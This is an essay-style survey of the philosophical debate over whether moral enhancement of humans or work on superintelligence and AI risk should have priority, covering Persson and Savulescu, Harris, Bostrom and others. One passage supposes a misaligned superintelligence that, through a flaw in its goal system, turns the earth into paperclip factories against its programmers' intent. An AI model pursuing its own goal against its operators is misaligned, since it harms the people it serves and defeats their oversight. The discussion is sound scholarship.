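# Moral enhancement of humans or machine intelligence: which should have priority for the future

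## What the choice is between

The choice between improving people morally and working on machine intelligence is about how to use limited money and talent. It is clearest for a foundation with a grant to give or a graduate choosing a field. The foundation could pay for a school programme in ethical reasoning, a trial of a drug that lowers aggression, or software that helps people keep to their own principles. It could instead pay for research that makes AI systems more capable, or for research on preventing them from doing harm. Philosophers who agree that humanity faces grave dangers disagree about which kind of work to choose, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

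### Moral enhancement

Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct, by any means. In their Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas classify such interventions by target, metric and means. The target is the feature of the person to be changed, such as a capacity for empathy or a tendency to violence. The metric is the scale for measuring improvement, which might mean fewer forbidden acts or more praiseworthy ones. The means are the process that produces the change.

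The three broad targets in the definition are motive, judgement and conduct. Motive is what a person cares about, and how much. Judgement is what she believes to be right, including whether she notices that a situation raises a moral question. Conduct is what she does. Better motives and judgement usually lead to better conduct, but neither guarantees it. *On defining moral enhancement*, a survey of the competing definitions, reports that the philosopher John Shook divides the process more finely, into five steps. A person must be sensitive to the moral features of a situation, think about what to do, reach the right answer, choose to follow it, and have the willpower to do so. She can fail at any of these steps.

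Suppose a professor of ethics has correctly concluded that regularly eating beef is wrong, but she orders the steak anyway. Another seminar on animal suffering would do little to change her behavior, because she already accepts its conclusion. She lacks a strong enough wish to act on it, or the habit of doing so.

Such professors probably exist in some numbers. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, describe a survey of American professors in which 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, while 37% said that they had eaten it at their last evening meal. Those two figures alone do not convict anyone, since the people who condemned meat and the people who ate it could be almost entirely different people. A third figure is more telling. Only 27% of the ethicists reported eating mammals at no meals in a week, which leaves 73% who ate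 some. If the same people answered all the questions, at least a third of the ethicists must both have condemned regular meat eating and have eaten meat weekly. (One meal a week may not be what they meant by "regularly", so the true share of people acting against their own judgement could be lower.)

The oldest means of moral enhancement are upbringing and teaching. Moral bioenhancement, the subject of most of the recent philosophical literature, uses biological means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. Typical examples, according to Forsberg and Douglas, are drugs that would reduce aggression, suppress unconscious racial bias or strengthen empathy. A moral aid is a device or program that helps people act or reason ethically without changing their biology. Institutions also improve conduct, often without changing people's motives. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian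 Savulescu give the example of pilots, doctors and chefs, who are responsible for hundreds of lives and whom laws and security measures discourage from abusing that position.

How attractive moral enhancement looks depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Almost nobody opposes it if it includes lessons in primary school, but it needs a much stronger defence if it means only drugs and genetic changes. *On defining moral enhancement* warns that either choice can bias the argument from the start. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher critical of radical enhancement, reserves the term for raising people above the normal human level, so giving a serial killer an ordinary sensitivity to suffering would count as therapy. The broad sense is more useful for deciding priority, because a funder who wants less cruelty has no reason to care whether the reduction comes from making the worst people ordinary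 or making ordinary people better.

Two other disputes over the definition do matter to a funder. Some writers count an intervention as moral enhancement if it aims at improvement, whereas the philosopher John Harris counts only what actually works. A grant for a drug trial pays for an attempt that may fail. Writers also differ over whether the thing to improve is the individual or the population. Suppose a government barred fertility clinics from implanting embryos with certain genes linked to antisocial personality disorder. The policy would change who is born, so it would not make any existing person better, but the society might end up with more people who behave well. Those who defend moral enhancement as a protection against catastrophe need it to improve the population, which is much harder than improving a few volunteers.

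Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of memory, reasoning or other intellectual capacities in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* lists drugs that improve memory as a standard example. Cognitive enhancement can overlap with moral enhancement, since a person who reasons better may also make better moral judgments. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris argues that moral enhancement must consist in large part of cognitive enhancement. This is plausible for people who do wrong through prejudice or ignorance, but it is less clear how a better memory would help the professor with the steak.

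### Superintelligence, and two kinds of work on AI

Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no single human can, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect. Bostrom notes, for example, that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. The definition allows any hardware, including a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

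The definition of superintelligence doesn't require good aims. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions better than people can, to the extent that reasoning and evidence settle them. He also thinks that its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. So machines, like humans, could judge well but act badly, though for a different reason. A human who does this usually has some wish to do right but has stronger wishes that conflict with it, whereas a machine might have no wish to do right.

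The phrase "effort spent on superintelligence" is ambiguous. It can mean AI capability work, which aims to make AI systems more capable, or AI risk work, the technical and political effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. Bostrom discusses separately what goals a superintelligence should have and whether to hasten or delay its arrival. A person can care a great deal about those goals and still want superintelligence to be built later or not at all.

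One aim of AI risk work is intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its operators want. Moral alignment means that a system's aims are ethically good. Bostrom describes two failures that illustrate the difference, although he uses neither term. In one, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine starts turning the earth into paperclip factories. That machine lacks intent alignment. In the other, the builders deliberately make a superintelligence that serves only themselves. If it serves them faithfully, it has intent alignment, and the problem is the builders' selfishness. Better engineering would prevent the first failure but not the second, so improving human beings is still relevant.

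Both camps appeal to the largest dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, use the narrower term "ultimate harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A nuclear war that killed everything would be both. A comfortable world in which people had irreversibly lost something essential to their flourishing could count as an existential catastrophe, but it would not be ultimate harm if life in it were still worth living.

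The complaint that superintelligence is a distraction rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, talent or attention. Engineers who make AI more capable might have built something that makes people behave better, and if powerful machines are dangerous, these engineers are also adding to the danger. Only the first objection applies to AI risk work, and it is weaker there because risk researchers and people working on moral enhancement are often trying to prevent the same catastrophes. Persson and Savulescu themselves list the deployment of artificial intelligence, alongside biological weapons and cyberterrorism, among the means by which perhaps millions of people may become able to destroy life on Earth. Huge spending on more capable machines is therefore no evidence that too much is spent on making them safe.

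The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably reduces one danger but also makes the system easier to sell. The funder has to ask what the net effect of such a project would be, rather than rely on its label.

### What priority means

For the foundation or the graduate, giving a cause priority means judging that the next unit of effort would do the most good there, even if another cause is more important in total. Let M(x) be the good that comes from a total effort x on moral enhancement, and A(y) the good that comes from a total effort y on AI. The next grant does more good in moral enhancement if M rises more steeply at x than A does at y, or M′(x) > A′(y), regardless of whether M(x) or A(y) is larger.

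Suppose that human wrongdoing threatens 1,000 units of harm over the coming century and advanced AI threatens 100. Suppose also that a grant could remove either 0.01% of the harm from wrongdoing, because nobody knows a reliable way to make large populations kinder, or 0.5% of the harm from AI. The grant would prevent 0.1 units of harm if spent on wrongdoing and 0.5 if spent on AI, so it should go to AI even though wrongdoing is a problem ten times larger. The result could reverse if AI risk already had more able researchers than it could use and moral enhancement had hardly any, because the next good researcher might then achieve far more in moral enhancement. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anything can be done about each problem and how much others are already doing, and showing that either problem is grave does not settle those questions.

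Returns usually diminish as more effort goes into one area, so a society with a large budget will often do best to divide it, moving money toward whichever side has the higher return until the two returns are equal. Harris had written as though one must choose between moral enhancement and human ingenuity, and Persson and Savulescu replied, "Why can't we have both?" They wanted research to continue at full speed, with some of it directed toward biological means of moral improvement. This is a reasonable answer for society as a whole, but it leaves open how large that share should be. It also gives less help to a graduate with one career, who cannot divide that career very finely. Her abilities matter too, so a trained pharmacologist and a trained programmer could accept the same estimates and rightly choose differently.

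Priority in this sense also differs from priority in time, since a small, cheap step may have to come before a large, expensive one. If it were unsafe to give powerful machines to people as they now are, some moral improvement would have to come before the machines, whatever share of the budget each received.

### How the question arose

Bertrand Russell raised this worry before there were computers, in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), a response to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's attractive picture of a future shaped by science. Russell thought that science mostly gives people more power to gratify their passions and leaves the passions as they were, and he concluded that "science is no substitute for virtue." He compared humans to dogs, which overeat when they have plenty of food because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger when food was scarce. He thought humans in an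 industrial society have the same trouble with fighting.

Russell also considered a biological remedy. He expected physiologists to learn to control emotion, perhaps through the glands, and he imagined a secret society of them kidnapping all the world's rulers on the same day and injecting them to make them benevolent. But he thought the physiologists would need the injection themselves before they wanted to do this. Without it, they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits to make them ferocious. He concluded that only people who were already kind would use such a treatment to make others kind. That left him hoping for a world government, which he expected to be imposed by force and to be cruel at first. He was not sure that the collapse of civilisation would be worse than such a government.

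Bostrom's 2003 paper brought machines into the argument by claiming that a superintelligence built with great care could help remove the other threats to human survival. In 2006 the physicist Stephen Hawking asked users of Yahoo Answers, a public question site, how the human race could survive another hundred years. Nearly 17,000 people had replied by the time CBS News published *Stephen Hawking Poses A Big Question*. Hawking's own answer was that humanity would be safe only after it had spread into space, which would take at least a century, and that in the meantime "perhaps we must hope that genetic engineering will make us wise and less aggressive". The Register (2006) printed the remark to mock it.

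Persson and Savulescu took Hawking's challenge seriously. Their 2008 paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* discussed it, as BioEdge's *Mandatory moral enhancement may be needed to avert Apocalypse* reported at the time, and argued that scientific progress was putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people while human morals stood still. Savulescu still defended Hawking's hope as plausible in a lecture that the University of Oxford (2010) recorded. He and Persson made the case at book length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

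These writers mostly compared moral enhancement with cognitive enhancement and with scientific progress in general. The direct contrast with intelligent machines came in 2020, when Haselager and Mecacci proposed in *Superethics Instead of Superintelligence* that neuroscience and AI should supply people with "moral crutches". They criticize a commercial gold rush toward ever smarter systems, which is an objection to AI capability work, so it is unclear what they would say to someone who works only on AI risk.

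### The four positions

Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral psychology has not kept up with our power, and that people must therefore become morally better, by biological means if teaching is not enough. Haselager and Mecacci think people mostly know what is right but fail to do it, so technology should help them act on their principles rather than add more intelligence to the world. Advocates of machine intelligence reply that a sufficiently capable and well-disposed machine would solve problems that people, however decent, cannot solve alone. Those who prioritize work on AI risk argue that powerful machines may arrive before anyone has improved human morals by much, and that the dangers of those machines need direct attention now.

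## The argument that human morality has fallen behind human power

For nearly all of human history, people lived in groups small enough that everyone knew each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think human moral psychology still fits those conditions. People care about their relatives and friends, return favours, resent cheats and distrust outsiders. But they now live in societies of millions, with technology that can affect the whole planet far into the future.

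In their 2008 paper Persson and Savulescu built an argument for moral enhancement on this mismatch. Harris, who rejects the argument, quotes its five claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. In shortened form they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do good on the same scale.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single people to harm millions.
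3. In a huge population some people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and is not likely to be possible soon.
5. Until effective moral enhancement arrives, scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness.

The 2008 paper's qualifier "in one respect" left open whether science does more good than harm overall. Persson and Savulescu later speculated that technological development turned for the worse overall about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means to destroy life on Earth, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still do not want research to stop, because they see almost no chance of removing this destructive power and expect the remedy to come from science.

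### Why morals might improve more slowly than technology

Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, explain why the gap should keep widening. One generation can hand its mathematics to the next, so technical knowledge accumulates. A person who becomes unusually kind or just takes most of that achievement to the grave, and every child has to begin moral training anew. Mathematicians have also turned their knowledge into calculators, whereas Persson and Savulescu think that nobody can turn moral competence into a device that helps later generations to be good. (The moral crutches that Haselager and Mecacci propose would be devices of this kind, if they worked.)

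In the chapter, Persson and Savulescu grant that moral doctrine has improved. Many more people now regard racial and sexual differences as morally irrelevant, and most societies punish less barbarously than they used to. But they think people are slow to absorb such doctrines deeply enough to live by them, and quick to abandon them when political conditions allow. Their examples are the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They say morality has improved far less than technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers.

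Harris reads the history more hopefully. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he argues that education, public disapproval and legislation have dramatically reduced racism within a hundred years, and he takes this as a blueprint for defeating it without drugs or genetic changes. The psychologist Steven Pinker has collected evidence of a wider decline in violence, and Persson and Savulescu accept much of it. They cite his estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of the population as the wars of a typical tribal society. But they argue that weapons have changed too, so one outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life on Earth.

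This is a good answer, and it makes the comparison over 2,500 years unnecessary. Moral and technological progress have no common unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to keep pace with the other. What matters is whether people are becoming more restrained fast enough to offset the growing damage a lapse can do. If people became half as likely to start a war but their weapons could kill a hundred times as many, expected deaths would be fifty times higher, even though morals had improved.

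### Why harm might be easier than benefit

Persson and Savulescu argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Their example is that most drivers could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but hardly any will get the chance to save several. A rescuer has to find people who are already in danger from a threat she can remove, while a killer doesn't have to wait for such an occasion. In 2008 they had cited the Virginia Tech shooting, in which Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time.

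Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, probably saving 290 people. Harris adds that giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps would take about as long as the shooting. A vaccination programme that eradicates a disease also keeps saving lives every year.

Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization a ten-year campaign covering every country. On a generous estimate, this saved 300 million lives. People who released a modified smallpox virus in every major airport might kill as many much sooner, and they would need less medical knowledge. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Killing a woman deprives her of her whole future, whereas saving her once provides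 only one of the many things she needs to have that future.

Harris is right that well-organised benefits can match very large harms, and the record of medicine supports him. But the case for moral enhancement could rest on the weaker claim that some harms are final. Harris argues that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu point out that a madman has to succeed only once, while the good person would still have to deal with the next madman or an asteroid.

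### Ultimate harm and the two routes to it

Ultimate harm, the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth, is the extreme case of a final harm. It is as great as the value of all the life it prevents, which might otherwise have continued for millennia. Persson and Savulescu note that nobody could provide an equally large benefit, because nobody can ensure that worthwhile life goes on forever.

Persson and Savulescu therefore give great weight to small chances of disaster. In 2008 they compared further scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. They thought entering it would be "almost crazy". Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that the gain is small only for people who are already comfortable. Someone whose crops have failed, or who has a disease that research might cure, could gain a great deal. This is a fair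 criticism of the lottery, though a large gain for the living still might not justify the risk if losing meant everyone's death.

Ultimate harm could come about through malice or neglect. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, which reviews the debate, lists nuclear and biological weapons as deliberate threats, and climate change, antibiotic resistance and the spread of diseases from animals to humans as threats from apathy. Threats of the second kind could cause ultimate harm without anyone intending it, if most people won't change their habits to prevent it.

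The 2012 chapter is mainly about neglect. According to Persson and Savulescu, people care too little about distant strangers and too much about the near future. They are numb to the suffering of large numbers of people, and they feel little responsibility for what they fail to do or for what they do along with millions of others. All of these weaknesses discourage a driver from doing anything about her exhaust's imperceptible contribution to global warming. According to the chapter, past societies restrained themselves when they were so small that everyone knew everyone else, or when a wise dictator ruled the whole territory. Neither condition holds for the Earth as a whole.

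Persson and Savulescu doubt that technology alone will solve the problem. Rich countries have long had the means to end much of the hunger and disease in poor ones, but have lacked the will to use them fully. They describe a similar problem with hydrogen fuel cell cars. Few people buy them because they are expensive and there is almost nowhere to refuel, and neither will change until more people buy them. The chapter also predicted that China's government would probably have no incentive to switch to making clean cars. China has since become the largest maker of electric cars, which suggests that industrial policy can bring about some of the changes that Persson and Savulescu thought would depend on moral motivation.

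Climate change would also have to be extraordinarily severe to make worthwhile life impossible forever. The chapter mentions a more plausible path to this ultimate harm, in which neglect leads to shortages of oil, water or farmland, and the shortages provoke wars fought with weapons of mass destruction.

### The risk from many actors

The danger from malice depends on how many people have the power to cause a catastrophe, as well as on how wicked they are. Suppose that N people each have this power, and that each uses it in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that any one of them refrains is 1 − p, so the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore

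1 − (1 − p)^N.

Over 50 years the exponent becomes 50N. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They start from a million people, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million.

| Case | N | p | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 39% |
| p halves | 1 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.5% | 22% |
| p halves and N grows tenfold | 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 5% | 92% |
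| p falls tenfold and N grows tenfold | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 million | 1% | 39% |

Each of the million people at the starting point is very unlikely to commit mass murder, but together they pose a greater risk than most people would accept. A treatment that halved everyone's inclination to mass murder would be a remarkable success, yet it would still leave a 22% risk over 50 years. Lowering that risk to 1% would require reducing p about fiftyfold, or about five-hundredfold if ten times as many people gained access to the weapons in the meantime.

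Partial enhancement is worth having in this model, but growth in the number of people with dangerous powers can easily outweigh its benefit. Artificial intelligence could contribute to that growth. Persson and Savulescu included it in their 2011 list of means of destruction, and a system that gave ordinary people the skills of a weapons scientist would increase that number even if it left everyone's morals unchanged.

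When the chance that any one person will attempt mass harm (p) is very small, the risk depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of people with the means to do it (N). Locking up dangerous materials so that only a tenth as many people can get them therefore reduces the risk about as much as moral enhancement that cuts p to a tenth. Better defences also help by making an attempt less likely to succeed. For example, Harris says that cognitively enhanced scientists might develop a vaccine against an engineered virus in time. Moral enhancement has to compete with both approaches for money, and this calculation gives no reason to prefer it to either.

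The percentages also depend on assumptions that may be false. Nobody has measured p, and if it were 1 in 100 billion, the starting risk over 50 years would be only about 0.05%. It is doubtful that a million people could each bring about ultimate harm, as opposed to a terrible attack that humanity would survive. People also don't always act independently. If dangerous people can act only in groups of ten, a million of them create at most 100,000 separate chances of ultimate harm.

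The least realistic assumption is that everyone is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the million pose all the risk, each with a yearly chance of 1 in a million. The total risk is the same as at the starting point, and a treatment that made the other 990,000 perfectly moral would leave it at 39% over 50 years. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accordingly assumes, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, that a society would have to apply moral bioenhancement to everyone to get the promised benefits. This is plausible for harm caused by malice but less so for harm caused by neglect. A democracy can pass a carbon tax with the support of a bare majority, so making half the population somewhat more concerned about the future could have a large effect.

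### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks people who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he contrasts making immoral acts impossible with making them wrong and giving people reasons to refrain. He thinks only the second respects people's freedom.

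Persson and Savulescu reply that moral bioenhancement takes no freedom away on either of two views of free will. If people can be free even though prior causes fully determine their choices, a treatment would merely cause them to choose well more often, just as a good character already does for virtuous people. If people are free only because prior causes do not fully determine their choices, no treatment could be completely effective, and people would remain free.

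This argument is too quick, because it would also imply that brainwashing, which works through ordinary causes too, leaves people free. The 2012 chapter concedes that biomedical treatment could undermine freedom if misused, as could education intense enough to amount to brainwashing. So it matters how the treatment works. A drug might give someone an urge to help others as irresistible as a kleptomaniac's urge to steal. Persson and Savulescu say they do not want this. They want to make ordinary people as morally motivated as those who are naturally most moral, and nobody thinks a naturally kind woman is unfree because she could not bring herself to torture a child.

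They also challenge the idea that praise requires the ability to do otherwise, using a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Suppose a man considers the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to him, a mechanism in his brain would have forced that decision if he had been about to make a wrong one. He could not have decided wrongly, but since the mechanism stayed idle and he decided for the same reasons anyone else would, it seems odd to deny him credit.

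Persson and Savulescu have imagined building something similar, a "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and prevents those that would lead to atrocious acts. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that this computer would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom it took away. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, argues that even if the freedom to fall is valuable, critics on Harris's side must still explain why it is worth more than people behaving morally.

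A better objection to the machine concerns whoever controls it. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's theory that freedom consists in not being at the mercy of another's power. On this theory, a slave is unfree even if his master happens never to interfere with him, and the God Machine could likewise make people unfree even if it never intervened. Frankfurt's example does not answer this objection, because it concerns whether the man deserves praise and leaves out who installed the mechanism and what else they might do with it.

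Harris goes further and says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. This is admirable as a choice about his own life, but it is a poor guide to policy on extinction, which would end freedom too.

### Whether the cure depends on the danger

Nobody yet knows how to make people reliably kinder with a drug, and finding out would take a great deal of science. Fenton argues that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu, because faster scientific progress would give malicious people better weapons, while slower progress would delay the discovery of moral bioenhancement. She adds that holding back cognitive enhancement could itself be fatal, since cleverer scientists might find a solution to climate change. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese build on Harris's objection that delaying cognitive enhancement would lead to deaths. They argue that the delay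 would also threaten moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu want to come first.

Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that society should keep research going at full speed and direct some of it toward moral enhancement. This also answers Fenton by removing the contradiction, but it weakens their original claim that moral enhancement must come before further gains in intelligence. If science continues at full speed, dangerous knowledge keeps spreading while researchers look for a remedy, and Persson and Savulescu admit that finding and applying one may take too long. Their remaining recommendation, to add moral enhancement to the research budget, is sensible but much more modest than the original claim.

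Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object to separating cognitive from moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu treat cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining knowledge, but Carter and Gordon think its proper aim is a flourishing intellect, which also requires wisdom. They describe a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics all day. He knows more facts than most people, but he neglects his friends and cannot make sensible everyday decisions, so his intellectual life is defective. If wisdom includes knowing how to live well, then it is also a moral good, and anyone who really aims at cognitive enhancement must aim at some moral improvement. Moral flourishing likewise has a cognitive part. They conclude that it makes little sense to forbid one kind of enhancement while requiring the other.

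Carter and Gordon may be right about what counts as enhancement, but a pill that improved a terrorist virologist's memory and concentration would help him make a weapon even if it made him no wiser. Persson and Savulescu could restate their warning as one about such pills. Carter and Gordon's argument is more useful for designing a research programme, because it favours treatments that improve judgement over those that only help people learn faster.

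### Whether flawed people would use the remedy

Russell imagined physiologists who could inject the world's rulers with kindness, but would do so only if they were already kind themselves. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* makes a related objection to Persson and Savulescu. Andersson thinks people good enough to run a worldwide programme of moral enhancement well don't need it. Some institution would have to write the programme's rules. If its members wrote them before being enhanced, the rules would reflect their moral defects. If enhancement began before anyone had written the rules, nobody fit to supervise it would be doing so.

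Persson and Savulescu raised this difficulty themselves in 2012, as a "bootstrapping problem". They do not expect the research to cost so much that selfish people would refuse to fund it. They are more worried about whether people would use the results wisely, given how unwisely people have used other technology. They have no solution, and say only that too much pessimism could lead people to drop a promising idea too early.

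Readers who commented on Andersson's post offered better replies. One pointed out that parents and teachers are imperfect too, so the objection would rule out moral education along with drugs. He also suggested that people are fallible rather than bad, since they mostly decide well but occasionally fail catastrophically, and that they can use their good judgement to guard against those failures. Another reader compared the morally weak to smokers, who can want to quit and so buy nicotine patches. Andersson answered that problems such as racism and global warming are systematic. A racist is probably a racist most of the time and acts on his convictions instead of struggling against them.

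The objection is therefore stronger for some moral failings than for others. The professor who keeps ordering steak against her own judgement might welcome a pill that strengthened her will. But a voter might refuse to pay a carbon tax because he doesn't much care about people in the next century. To benefit from moral enhancement, he would have to accept a treatment meant to make him willing to pay. It is hard to see why he would take it unless he already wished he cared more.

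Developing the treatment also requires some generosity. *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* (2018) points out that many healthy people would have to take part in trials of the drugs, perhaps at unreasonable risk, and that the drugs would then have to affect most people's brains similarly. Each person might prefer that others take the risk.

### Dangerous people with moral convictions

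Torres argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agents but make it considerably worse from others. This challenges the argument about malice, which holds that the people who threaten the world are wicked, so making them more moral makes everyone safer. Suppose a man believes that human life contains so much suffering that he ought to end it painlessly, and only laziness and fear of prison have stopped him so far. A drug that made him more determined to do what he thought right would be a disaster. A drug that increased his compassion might be no better, since compassion is his reason for wanting to end human life.

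Persson and Savulescu can reply that they want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, not just determination. They also expect the treatment to accompany moral reasoning. But they describe the enhancement they recommend as largely motivating people to do what they already believe is right. This would do good in most people, because their beliefs about killing are sound, but it would do harm in a fanatic, as Andersson also noted in the discussion of his post. In the calculation above, a treatment could lower p for almost everyone and still raise the total risk if it raised p steeply enough for a few people.

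### Compulsory and voluntary enhancement

Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement, if developed, "would be compulsory." This follows from their worry about malice, because people who plan mass murder are unlikely to volunteer for it. In 2012 they proposed that some children should undergo moral bioenhancement without their consent. They argued that children do not consent to moral education either, and that character is easier to influence while it is forming. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they argue that people have a duty to try to develop and apply safe, cost-effective means of becoming more likely to do as they ought. People can have such a duty even if no law enforces it.

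Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, report that Persson and Savulescu no longer advocate compulsion in their recent writings but have not come out against it. Rakić and Ćirković reject compulsion. In their view, humanity seems to face a choice between extinction and a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by watching everyone. Someone could make a new pathogen in a basement laboratory, and the authorities could hardly find all such laboratories without drastic surveillance. Better surveillance technology could also make a future totalitarian regime much harder to overthrow than past ones. Rakić and Ćirković regard freedom as essential to being human, so they count its loss as already a degree of existential harm.

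Rakić and Ćirković propose voluntary moral enhancement, through both education and biological means, to avoid both outcomes. It should help people consider the longer-term consequences of their decisions and respect the liberty of others. They hope it will eventually produce "post-persons", beings who reliably act on their moral beliefs and so have a higher moral status than present humans. Agar fears that such beings might sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people now experiment on monkeys. Rakić and Ćirković reply that morally superior beings would probably feel a duty not to harm those who had brought them into existence, but this makes the safety of ordinary people depend heavily on gratitude.

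The more immediate problem is that the wrong people would volunteer. One reader of Andersson's post suggested that jobs might supply the incentive to take an effective treatment. If employers preferred police officers, doctors and teachers who could show they had taken it, ambitious people would take it too, including many who already thought themselves moral enough. The treatment could spread widely without a law requiring it. Another reader answered that employers might reward loyalty, and governments ideological conformity, instead of concern for everyone's interests. Job incentives also wouldn't reach someone working alone in a basement laboratory with no employer.

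Compulsory treatment is not obviously better than voluntary treatment at reaching a man who can hide a laboratory from the police, since he can probably avoid the treatment too. A state that watched its citizens closely enough to catch him avoiding it would have a good chance of finding the laboratory. Compulsion has a clearer advantage with children, whom the state could treat before they had any plans to hide, but it would then take decades for most of the adult population to have been treated.

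A voluntary scheme looks more promising against neglect. It could help change climate policy without reaching the most callous people, provided enough voters took part to shift elections. Some of them would have to be people who now vote against costly measures, since treating only existing supporters would add few votes.

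## The proposal to build technology for ethical conduct rather than greater intelligence

Instead of drugs or genetic changes, Haselager and Mecacci propose moral aids that help people live up to the principles they already have. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans are already the smartest species on the planet and do not need more intelligence.
2. They have little trouble formulating ethical rules.
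3. They have trouble putting the rules into practice, because their capacity to act ethically and with empathy seems underdeveloped.
4. Cognitive neuroscience and AI can supply "moral crutches" that would help.

Haselager and Mecacci want engineers to keep using AI but to build different things with it. AI is one of the two sciences that would supply the crutches they propose.

Premise 1 is the weakest. It compares humans with other animals, which does not show whether humans are clever enough for the problems they face. But the proposal does not need this premise, because even if more intelligence would be useful, a foundation might do more good by helping people behave better with the intelligence they have.

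### Why people fall short of their own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gives examples that support premise 3. A woman who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in the nearest bin. People who sincerely believe in equality may still show racial bias when they judge others. People who oppose violence can become aggressive when their blood sugar is low. Governments also respond inconsistently to disease. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. People react more strongly to a sudden, unfamiliar disaster than to a steady loss of life.

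These failures need different remedies. The woman with the cup has a good principle and is willing to follow it, but she lacks information. A program that showed her the right bin would be a small aid to her intelligence. The contrast between superethics and superintelligence is therefore less clear, because acting on a principle often takes knowledge and calculation as well as good will.

### Whether people already know the rules

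Premise 2 holds for many everyday wrongs. An official who takes a bribe knows she shouldn't, and a new moral theory would not help her. The premise is less plausible when accepted rules conflict. Suppose a city official is choosing a firm to supply school uniforms, and the cheapest bidder treats its workers badly. She ought to spend public money carefully and avoid supporting the mistreatment of workers. A utilitarian would compare the effects on everyone's welfare. Someone else might think her first duty is to the taxpayers who employ her. A moral crutch would have to apply one of these views or leave the decision to her.

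Technology also creates cases that older rules do not cover. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give the example of the mechanical ventilator, which can keep a patient's body alive after the brain has stopped working. It allowed doctors to preserve organs for transplant that they would previously have lost, but they had to ask whether it was right to keep a body alive for that purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that it was, preferably with the patient's prior consent, and the debate led to a new definition of death. A device that helped doctors follow the established rules could not have settled this question.

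In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer distinguishes direct moral enhancement, which aims to produce particular ideas, motives or behaviours, from indirect moral enhancement, which makes people more reliable at reaching the right ones without specifying them in advance. Following John Stuart Mill, Schaefer argues that disagreement is valuable, and that this counts against spreading direct enhancement widely, even where most people agree about what is right. If a device had helped people in 1750 to follow accepted morality more consistently, some of them would have returned escaped slaves more diligently.

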